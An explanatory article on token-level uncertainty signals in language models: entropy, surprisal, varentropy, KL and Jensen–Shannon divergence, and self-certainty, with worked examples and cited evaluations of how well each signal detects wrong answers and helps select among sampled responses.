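# Token-level entropy and KL divergence as uncertainty signals in language-model generation: what each measures and what each costs

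## Next-token distributions and the kinds of uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, given the text so far. Chatbots and coding assistants generate all their output by repeating this prediction. Anyone with access to the probabilities can see, during generation, how strongly the model favours one continuation over the others. Researchers mostly use two measures for this. Token entropy measures how spread out one prediction is, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one prediction is from another. Engineers use both to decide when a model should try several continuations, stop, or decline to answer. They hope that a model is more likely to be wrong when it spreads its probability widely. This sometimes holds and sometimes fails badly, because the probabilities are for the next token rather than for the answer being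 correct.

### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are usually single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) note that current models have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens. At every step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including those that would make no sense in context.

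The network first produces a score for each token. These scores, or logits, can be any real number. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four words to show how a model might continue the prompt "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is used to compute every signal discussed below.

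An operator can divide all the logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, argue that changing the temperature effectively amounts to using a different language model. This matters when measuring uncertainty because the same logits can produce a sharply peaked or nearly even distribution depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to what the model has learned.

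A decoding method then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which makes the output deterministic and, according to Jurafsky and Martin, generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Each unlikely token is rarely drawn, but there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one often enough to produce weird sentences. Practical systems therefore lower the temperature or exclude the least likely tokens before sampling.

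A forward pass, one run of the network, yields one next-token distribution for the current position. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each new position draws on all the earlier ones, but their intermediate results do not change, so the system stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the work into prefilling, which processes the prompt and fills the cache, and decoding, which extends the text and the cache one token at a time. *PrefillOnly* (2025) puts the cache at around 12 GB for a request of 100,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized model. Continuations with the same beginning can share the cache for that part, which helps when generating several.

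Each next-token distribution depends on the tokens already chosen, so it describes only what could follow those tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is easy to compute for one answer but infeasible for all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, so measures of uncertainty over whole answers usually rely on a small number of samples.

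### Surprisal and log loss

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the text continues "all the fish", and the model gives "all" 0.44, then "the" 0.77, then "fish" 0.90. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.11. Their sum, 1.19, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole phrase (about 0.30). Their average is 0.40, but a single unexpected token can dominate the average. If the last word had instead been one with a probability of only 0.01, its surprisal would be 4.61 and the average would rise to 1.90.

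Log loss, or cross-entropy, is this average taken over text that the model did not write. If the three words come from a book, 0.40 is the model's log loss on them. If the model sampled the words itself, the arithmetic is the same, but the result no longer tests the model's predictions against text from another source. A model that repeated one false sentence with near certainty would show almost no surprisal on its own output.

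A base model is trained only to predict text, by reducing log loss over a large corpus. Its probabilities therefore estimate what a writer would put next, even if that writer is mistaken.

Post-training then adjusts the base model using example instructions and responses, human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Because these stages reward good responses as well as accurate prediction, they can worsen calibration, the agreement between the model's probabilities and observed frequencies. A probability of 0.9 may then correspond to a different observed frequency than it did before post-training.

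### What "is the model unsure?" can mean

The prompt "Name a city in the UK" has dozens of correct answers, including London, Leeds and Bristol, and a model with ordinary training has seen all of them many times. The next token is highly uncertain, and so is the meaning of the answer, because Leeds and Bristol are different answers. But the answer will almost certainly be correct whichever token the model generates, and the model has all the knowledge the question requires.

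A model asked for the birth year of an obscure person, such as a village organist whose dates appear nowhere in the training text, may again spread probability over many next words, and over answers that differ in meaning. But here only one answer is right, and the model will probably miss it because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

Suppose the model gives 0.25 to each of four cities in the first case and 0.25 to each of four years in the second, treating a year as one token. Any formula that uses only these probabilities, including entropy, the top probability, and the distance from a uniform distribution, returns the same value for both prompts and so can't distinguish them.

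The choice of wording can also make the next token uncertain. In an example from Herbold and Lemmerich, a model asked for the capital of Scotland might begin with "The capital of Scotland is" or "It is". The first token is then uncertain although the meaning, Edinburgh, is settled. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the wider field, mainly criticizes token-level probability in language models for mixing variation in language with doubt about meaning.

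*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) documents a case similar to the organist example. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. In this case the disagreement between samples showed that the model didn't know the answer, but samples won't always disagree when a model doesn't know. A model can assign a probability of 0.9 to a wrong birth year because a better-known person with the same name was born that year, or because the training text repeats a mistake. Aichberger and colleagues defend uncertainty estimates as useful indicators of error, but concede that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly when the training data are consistent but wrong.

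A model can also answer wrongly despite having the information it needs, or correctly without it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. They attribute the error to the model being badly suited to the task, because it receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". A related model that spells the word out in its reasoning counts correctly. A guess at an unknown birthday, meanwhile, will be right by chance about once in 365 tries.

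### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The literature classes these cases as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfectly informed predictor, because several continuations are acceptable. The spread over cities is aleatoric, since even someone who knew everything about the UK could not say which city the next response will name. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know and could in principle learn. The spread over years is epistemic, because full knowledge of the organist would put all the probability on one year. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) makes much the same distinction, with creative storytelling as an example of the first kind and niche technical facts or recent events as examples of the second.

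For isolated facts, epistemic uncertainty has a measurable source. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns in other data, so the date must appear in its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), the output distribution tends to flatten when knowledge is missing, which makes a spread-out distribution worth examining. But the distribution also flattens when several continuations are valid, and the survey of deep learning methods concludes that per-token entropy cannot by itself separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

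The division is less clean than it looks from the two prompts. Much of the work on aleatoric uncertainty concerns ambiguous questions, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the championship. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) studies such questions and sets aside clear questions with several valid answers, such as the one about a UK city. Aichberger and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the entropy of a given model's output. By that usage, the spread over the organist's birth years would count as aleatoric, even though a better-informed model would not have it. The definition in terms of a perfectly informed predictor avoids this problem, but nobody has such a predictor.

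Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. In their example, a learner's data leave only two hypotheses, that an event always happens or that it never does. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. They also cite tests on image classifiers in which supposedly separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated. Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on the circumstances. An ambiguous question is irreducibly uncertain for a model that has to answer at once, but a model that can ask the user what they meant can easily resolve it.

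These objections count against reporting an exact number for each of the two kinds of uncertainty. They matter much less when the distinction is used to decide what to do next, and the city and organist examples are clear enough for that.

### Scoring a signal with AUROC

Researchers test whether a signal tracks error by marking answers right or wrong and checking whether the wrong ones score as more uncertain. They usually summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a random right one, with ties counting half. Here are five invented answers, most uncertain first.

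| Answer | Uncertainty score | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.5 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. A ranks above all three right answers. C ranks above D and E but below B. The signal orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

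AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. It also doesn't determine which threshold to use. Flagging scores of 0.5 or higher catches both errors but also flags one good answer, while flagging only scores above 0.8 avoids that false alarm but misses one error.

Real figures tend to be lower than this one. On MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.746 for mean token entropy, which averaged 0.371 in wrong responses and 0.177 in right ones. This means that in roughly one in four pairs of a right and a wrong response, the right one has the higher entropy. Mathematics suits this measure because a problem normally has one right answer, as the birth-year question does. The AUROC should fall if the test also includes prompts like the one about UK cities, because correct answers to those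 would have high entropy too.

It also matters what the signal is meant to detect. Nahum and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.63 for their best method and 0.61 for the best rival at telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones. Those figures don't measure how well either method would find wrong answers.

### The decisions a signal has to serve

Which kind of uncertainty matters depends on what the system will do with the signal. Branching, which means continuing one partial text in several ways and keeping or comparing the results, helps when the alternatives lead to answers of different quality. It would not help with the city prompt, where all the branches would be right, or with the organist prompt, where it would produce more guesses and no way to choose among them. It can help with a mathematics problem, where a single token may determine which of two methods the model uses. High entropy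 alone does not identify such tokens. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that high entropy can accompany productive exploration as well as confusion, and that low entropy can mean premature commitment to a wrong path.

It makes sense to stop reasoning once more of it would not change the answer. This depends on the meaning of the final answer, so uncertainty about the next word can be misleading. Deciding whether to abstain requires an estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong, weighed against the penalty for error. Even a good ranking of answers by uncertainty does not provide that probability. For example, under a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so answering beats "I don't know" only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.9.

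The source of the uncertainty determines what help, if any, a model should seek. Only the user can say which championship they had in mind. A search tool might find the organist's birth year, and asking the user to clarify that question would waste their time. The request for a UK city needs neither a search nor a clarifying question, even if its next-token distribution is the flattest of the three.

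## Token entropy: how spread out the next-token distribution is

Token entropy is the expected surprisal at one position, judged by the model's own probabilities. To compute it, multiply the surprisal of each possible token by that token's probability and add up the results:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Tokens with zero probability contribute nothing. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The formula uses only the distribution, so a program can compute entropy before the decoding method picks a token.

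Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their surprisals, using natural logarithms, are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 nats. The entropy is the average of these weighted by probability, 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits with base-2 logarithms. Exponentiating the entropy in nats gives the effective number of options. Here e^0.90 is about 2.5, so the distribution is as uncertain as a uniform distribution over about 2.5 tokens.

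Entropy over n tokens is highest when all of them are equally likely. This maximum is log n, or 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000. Dividing entropy by the maximum gives a value between 0 and 1, which is 0.08 for the example. This helps in comparing models with different vocabularies, but the values for real predictions are mostly near 0 because most tokens make no sense in any given context, and even ten equally likely tokens give a value of only 0.2.

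In *Top-b*, Halder and Dabre (2026) use this normalized entropy in a sampler that admits less likely tokens when entropy is high. They tested it with a small Gemma 3 model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Their sampler had the lowest average entropy of the seven they compared, but two of the others got slightly more answers right (23.9 and 23.3 per cent, against 22.9).

### What entropy says about the top token

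Low entropy guarantees that one token is well ahead. No token is more probable than the top one, so none has a lower surprisal. Entropy is an average of surprisals, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Therefore

H ≥ −log p_max, which means p_max ≥ e^−H

When the entropy is 0.90 nats, the top token must have a probability of at least 0.41, and in the example it has 0.6. At 0.1 nats, the minimum rises to 0.90. The top token's probability equals the minimum only when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely.

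The same inequality means that entropy can't be low when the top probability is modest. In an example from Halder and Dabre, the model assigned "4" a probability of only 0.3975 after the prompt "2+2=", so its entropy was at least 0.92 nats on an easy question. But entropy can also be high when one token is far more likely than any other. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and the other half is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, the entropy is about 6.4 nats.

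### Surprisal, top probability, margin and varentropy

Several other measures can be computed from the same distribution. The top probability ignores how the remaining probability is divided. The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. Varentropy is the variance of surprisal, Σ p (log p)² − H², and is zero when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) treats entropy, top probability, margin and surprisal as separate signals. It is easy to construct distributions on which they disagree.

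| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Top probability | Margin | Varentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 0.9, forty at 0.0025 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.12 |
| One at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3.83 |
| Four tokens at 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

An even choice between two tokens can have the same entropy as a strong preference for one token with a long tail of unlikely alternatives. The probability of the most likely token distinguishes these two cases, but it is 0.5 both for the even choice and for one token at 0.5 followed by fifty at 0.01. The margin between the top two probabilities is zero for both two and four equally likely tokens.

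Varentropy separates some distributions with equal entropy. A high value indicates a mixture of likely and very unlikely tokens, but researchers sometimes misread it. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, a software tool for inspecting these signals, interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a model torn between several distinct options. But the simplest case of this, an even split between two tokens, has a varentropy of zero.

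Unlike all of these, surprisal depends on which token comes next. In the 0.6/0.3/0.1 example, the entropy is 0.90 whichever token follows, but the surprisal is 0.51 for the most likely token and 2.30 for the least likely. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses surprisal minus entropy to measure how unexpected a token was given the model's uncertainty beforehand. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the lowest surprisal, so by the inequality above, that token's surprisal never exceeds the entropy.

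If a model samples from its unmodified distribution, surprisal equals entropy on average. On text that somebody else wrote, average surprisal and average entropy agree only if the model's uncertainty matches its actual errors. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compared them on books and scientific documents and found that average surprisal exceeded average entropy by only 0 to 4 per cent, with either sixteen tokens or a hundred kilobytes of context. Figures from Ahmed and colleagues imply a larger gap for a model with only 135 million parameters, which averaged 2.46 nats of surprisal and 1.70 nats of entropy on the preamble of the US Declaration of Independence.

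### Cases where entropy misleads

Suppose a model assigns "big" and "large" probabilities of 0.5 each as the next word in a description of a house, and does the same for "1912" and "1913" as the year a bridge opened. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, but either adjective will do, while the model will state a false date at least half the time. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives similar harmless cases, such as high entropy around the filler "umm", or a low probability for "essentially" where "basically" or "roughly" would be just as good. Semantic entropy, which is computed over the meanings of several sampled answers, is one attempt to remove this noise.

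Entropy is close to zero when a model is confidently wrong. If the model gives 0.99 to a wrong year and 0.01 to another, the entropy is only 0.06 nats. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took trivia questions that a model consistently got right when asked directly, then used other prompts with the same meaning to induce mistakes. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 9 and 43 per cent of these mistakes were made with high certainty. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), also found wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy, so sampling several answers doesn't always expose the error.

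*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so low entropy can accompany either a refusal or a confident factual answer. It also found that the usual relation between entropy and error reversed on questions about citations.

In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (2025), Ma, Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-2, an older open-weight model, to name a US president. Like the request for a UK city, this has many right answers, and the most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377. The model gave a much higher probability to its answer about the future of the universe, which physicists have not settled. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model's training data included many presidents but only one hypothesis about the universe.

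Where the uncertainty appears depends on how the tokenizer splits words. If "1912" and "1913" are single tokens, the 0.69 nats fall on the year. If the tokenizer splits off the last digit, "191" has zero entropy and the final digit has all 0.69 nats. The total is the same because a word's entropy equals the entropy of its first piece plus the expected entropy of the rest, but the average per token is halved. More often the uncertainty falls on the first piece, which largely determines the rest. Ma and colleagues therefore score a word by its most uncertain token. This also covers exceptions such as one in *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), where "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token and differ only in the second.

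In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) examined passages that annotators had marked as hallucinated, typically six to eight tokens long, in the output of four open-weight models. Entropy separated the first token of these passages from ordinary tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was barely above 0.5. Once a model has begun a false statement, the rest can be predictable. Even for first tokens, the result varied widely between responses.

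### The effect of temperature

Raising the temperature raises the entropy of a single next-token distribution unless its tokens are already equally likely. The 0.6/0.3/0.1 example has an entropy of 0.59 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.04 at 2. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that changing the temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability, and that the change can be applied directly to the probabilities, without the logits.

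The rate at which entropy changes with temperature depends on varentropy, the variance of the log-probabilities. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves, for a softmax elsewhere in the network, that the derivative of entropy with respect to temperature is the variance of the logits divided by the cube of the temperature. The same result holds for next-token distributions. At a temperature of 1, log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant, so the variance of the logits is the varentropy.

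Two distributions with the same entropy can react very differently to a change in temperature. A distribution with two tokens at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any temperature. A distribution with one token at 0.9 and forty at 0.0025 each also has 0.69 nats at a temperature of 1, but its entropy falls to 0.004 at 0.5 and rises to 3.13 at 2. An entropy threshold is therefore only meaningful at the temperature it was set for, and the simplest precaution is to compute entropy at a temperature of 1 whatever temperature the sampler uses.

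Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common belief that a higher temperature makes whole texts more diverse. Their result about entropy holds for one prediction with the preceding text fixed. Over a whole text, a higher temperature also changes the text that later predictions are based on. For example, an unlikely first token might lead to a passage with only one plausible continuation.

### Evidence in the logits

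Ma and colleagues attribute entropy's failure on the presidents question to the softmax. They compare a model whose training data contained a question three times, with answers a, b and c, to one whose data contained it 3,000 times, with the same three answers. Both models might assign each answer a probability of one third. The researchers argue that only the logits would show how much evidence supported those probabilities. The softmax produces the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, from logits of 20 and 18 as from logits of 30 and 28.

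Their method, LogTokU, treats the largest logits at each position as amounts of evidence. Formally, these become the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible next-token distributions. The method computes the expected entropy under the Dirichlet, which it calls aleatoric uncertainty, and a score for missing evidence, which it calls epistemic uncertainty:

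EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

This is 2/40, or 0.05, for logits of 20 and 18, and 2/60, or 0.033, for logits of 30 and 28. A token is flagged as unreliable only if both kinds of uncertainty are high, so a choice among many well-known presidents should not be flagged.

Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU with six Llama models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LogTokU achieved AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80, which were 0.02 to 0.07 higher than entropy's on the same model. In these tests, an answer counted as right if its automatic similarity score against a reference answer was high enough. When another language model judged correctness instead, the gains over entropy shrank to 0.004 to 0.06, and on the largest LLaMA-2 model a version of semantic entropy did marginally better. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, LogTokU's lead over entropy also fell from 0.07 when each response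 was scored by its 25 least reliable tokens to only 0.003 when all tokens counted.

A more serious weakness of the theory is that softmax discards the logits' common level. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but lowers LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that training limits the level in practice. They rewrite the loss to include a term that resembles a penalty on large logits, and prove that each training step increases the total of the largest ones. But the rewritten loss still doesn't change when all the logits rise together. The proof also assumes that training adjusts each logit directly, when it actually adjusts weights that affect predictions in every context. The test results suggest that the level may still carry useful information, but none of the experiments measured how often a question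 appeared in the model's training data.

The aleatoric part also has a problem, because it treats logits of 20 and 18 as evidence in a ratio of 53 to 47, although the model gives the first token a probability of 88 per cent.

Ma and colleagues rule out LogTokU for distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's output probabilities, because distillation loses the strength of evidence. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still applies the idea to a small model trained to reproduce a closed model's responses. *Semantic Energy* (2025) instead uses logits to score groups of sampled answers with the same meaning.

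### Contradictions between candidate tokens

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the probabilities and also checking whether the likely tokens are compatible. In its example, a model is generating a laptop price that begins "$1,". If the probability is split between "699" and "499", the uncertainty is about a fact, whereas a later split between "an" and "the" is only about wording.

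Their method, KTC, takes the 24 most likely tokens at each position and estimates whether each pair is contradictory. It assumes that contradictory tokens, such as two prices, can replace each other in a text and so appear next to the same words. KTC therefore compares each token's most frequent neighbours on Wikipedia. Pairs with the same neighbours get a non-contradiction score near 0, and pairs with none in common get 1. KTC combines these scores with the token probabilities in a matrix and applies the entropy formula to its eigenvalues. If all the candidates contradict one another, the result is the ordinary entropy of those 24 tokens. If none do, the result is close to zero, however evenly the probability is spread.

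Synonyms can replace each other too, so this rule might not treat "big" and "large" differently from two dates. Dentan and colleagues tested it on word pairs written by a language model. Synonyms scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.57 for related words with different meanings, such as "France" and "Germany". Pairs of months scored an appropriately low 0.24, but pairs of animals scored 0.83, so the rule would treat uncertainty between two species much like uncertainty between two wordings. None of the ten categories of related words consisted of numbers, even though the main example is a price.

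Discounting similar words would not solve the problem. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) does this in a study of grammar, measuring similarity by the words' vectors. That makes sense for grammar, but "1912" and "1913" are similar in most respects, and the difference between them can make a statement false.

Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 9,359 claims generated by 16 models in four languages. Its AUROC for finding false claims was 0.68, hardly better than token entropy's 0.67. Its lead was larger among the claims ranked most suspicious. Up to the point where each method had found a fifth of the false claims, average precision was 0.78 for KTC, 0.70 for entropy, and 0.69 for CCP, a much slower method that uses a second language model to detect contradictions.

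These figures somewhat overstate KTC's performance because its developers chose its best settings on the same claims. With those settings, KTC had an average precision of 0.94 on a larger, automatically labeled set, compared with 0.89 for entropy, but CCP matched KTC. KTC also has a weakness in its design, which gives all 24 candidates equal weight in the compatibility calculation, including those with almost no probability. With one of the recommended settings, two contradictory dates with probability 0.5 each would score only about 0.08 nats, instead of 0.69, if neither contradicted any of the other 22 tokens.

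## KL divergence, and what comparing a prediction with a uniform distribution adds

Entropy describes one distribution by itself. KL divergence compares two, p and q. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If tokens come from p but we predict them with q, the average surprisal is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q), so the divergence is the extra average surprisal from using q instead of p.

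Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence. Suppose p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives them 0.5 each. KL(p‖q) is 0.37 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.51 nats. The second is larger because q gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that p gives only 0.1.

If q assigns zero probability to a token that p could produce, KL(p‖q) is infinite, however unlikely that token is under p. For example, if p assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and q assigns them 1 and 0, KL(p‖q) is infinite but KL(q‖p) is only 0.69 nats. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but samplers that exclude unlikely tokens do, and so can rounding very small numbers.

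### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which it reaches when the distributions share no possible tokens. It is 0.10 for the first pair above and 0.22 for the pair with infinite KL. The bounded scale can make thresholds easier to set. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), which counts the tokens where a model and a smaller auxiliary model diverge, found that the best threshold varied less between models with JS than with KL in either order.

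Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.4 for the first pair. It is also the most that p and q can disagree about the probability of any event, such as the next token being a digit. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

For the first pair, the limit is 0.43. A small KL therefore guarantees that two predictions assign nearly the same probability to any set of tokens. However, KL can be large even when total variation is small. If p assigns 0.01 to a token to which q assigns 0, total variation can be as low as 0.01 while KL is infinite.

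This matters when a program sees only the most likely tokens. If the unseen tokens have a total probability of 1 per cent under each distribution, treating them as a single token can understate total variation by at most 0.01, but it can understate KL by any amount. For this reason, *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on post-training a coding model, uses total variation for its main results and gives KL results only with an extra condition on the unseen tokens.

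### Which distributions, and in which order

To interpret a KL value, readers need to know which two distributions it compares and in which order. Researchers compare a model's prediction with a uniform distribution, with another model's prediction, or with the same model's prediction in a different context. A value near zero means that the model is very unsure if the comparison is with a uniform distribution, but only that the two predictions are similar in the other cases. For example, if two models both give 0.5 to "1912" and 0.5 to "1913", the divergence between their predictions is zero, although neither model favours one date over the other.

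The uniform distribution u gives every token in the vocabulary V the same probability, 1/|V|. With the model's prediction first, the divergence from u is

KL(p‖u) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(|V| pᵢ) = log|V| + Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ = log|V| − H(p)

The KL divergence of a prediction from a uniform distribution is the natural log of the vocabulary size minus the prediction's entropy. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an entropy of 0.90 nats, it is 11.51 − 0.90 = 10.61 nats. It ranks a model's predictions in exactly the opposite order to entropy, so it detects and misses the same errors.

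Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, object that very different distributions can have the same entropy, and propose measuring a prediction's deviation from uniform by KL(p‖u). By the identity above, distributions with the same entropy also have the same KL(p‖u), so this measure can't distinguish them either. Their training method can, because it actually uses the JS divergence between each prediction and the average prediction over the response, which depends on which tokens are likely.

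### Self-certainty

Putting the uniform distribution first gives a different quantity, because every token in the vocabulary now has the same weight:

KL(u‖p) = −log|V| − (1/|V|) Σᵢ log pᵢ

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, average this over the tokens of a response and call the result self-certainty. It depends almost entirely on tokens that the model almost never produces, which hardly affect entropy. This is because, in a vocabulary of 100,000, self-certainty gives even the most likely token a weight of only 1 in 100,000.

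A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the difference.

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p), self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| 0.97, 0.0299, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.135 | 1.25 | 4.45 |
| 0.49995, 0.49995, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.694 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The first two distributions have the same top probability and similar entropies, but the second has more than twice the self-certainty. The difference comes from two tokens whose combined probability is 2 per cent in the first distribution and 0.01 per cent in the second. The third distribution is split nearly evenly between two tokens, yet has a much higher self-certainty than the first, in which one token has 97 per cent. Self-certainty rises as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, even if the remaining tokens are about equally likely.

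In terms of logits, self-certainty at one position is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the average logit, minus log|V|. When one token dominates, this is roughly the top logit minus the average logit, minus log|V|. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change self-certainty, but it does change the evidence score of Ma and colleagues.

Self-certainty values are much larger on real vocabularies. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a shop charges $5 for a glass but only 60 per cent of that for every second glass, and the model has to price 16 glasses. A response with the right answer, $64, had a self-certainty of 17.81, while one that applied the discount again to each successive glass and reached $12.50 had a self-certainty of 17.13. Adding log|V| to 17.81 gives an average surprisal of over 29 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹³ for a typical token in the vocabulary.

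### Choosing among several answers

Kang and colleagues used self-certainty for best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps one. They generated 64 responses to each question in LiveBench-Math with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they selected the response with the highest self-certainty, accuracy kept rising as N increased to 32 and 64. When they selected by entropy, perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) or a measure based on squared probabilities, accuracy levelled off or fell after N = 16.

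They then compared self-certainty with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. The percentages below are for 64 responses per question on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of Python code), and 32 on LiveBench-Math.

| Selection method | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
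| Highest self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority vote | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

Self-certainty alone beat taking the first usable answer but lost to majority voting by 2 to 7 points. The method in the last row combines self-certainty with voting. It ranks the responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^1.2. This gained at most 0.7 points over majority voting, and Kang and colleagues chose the exponent by trying several on the same benchmarks. Averaging self-certainty over the responses that share an answer did far worse, with 32.94 per cent on MATH, because one confident response can make a rare answer win.

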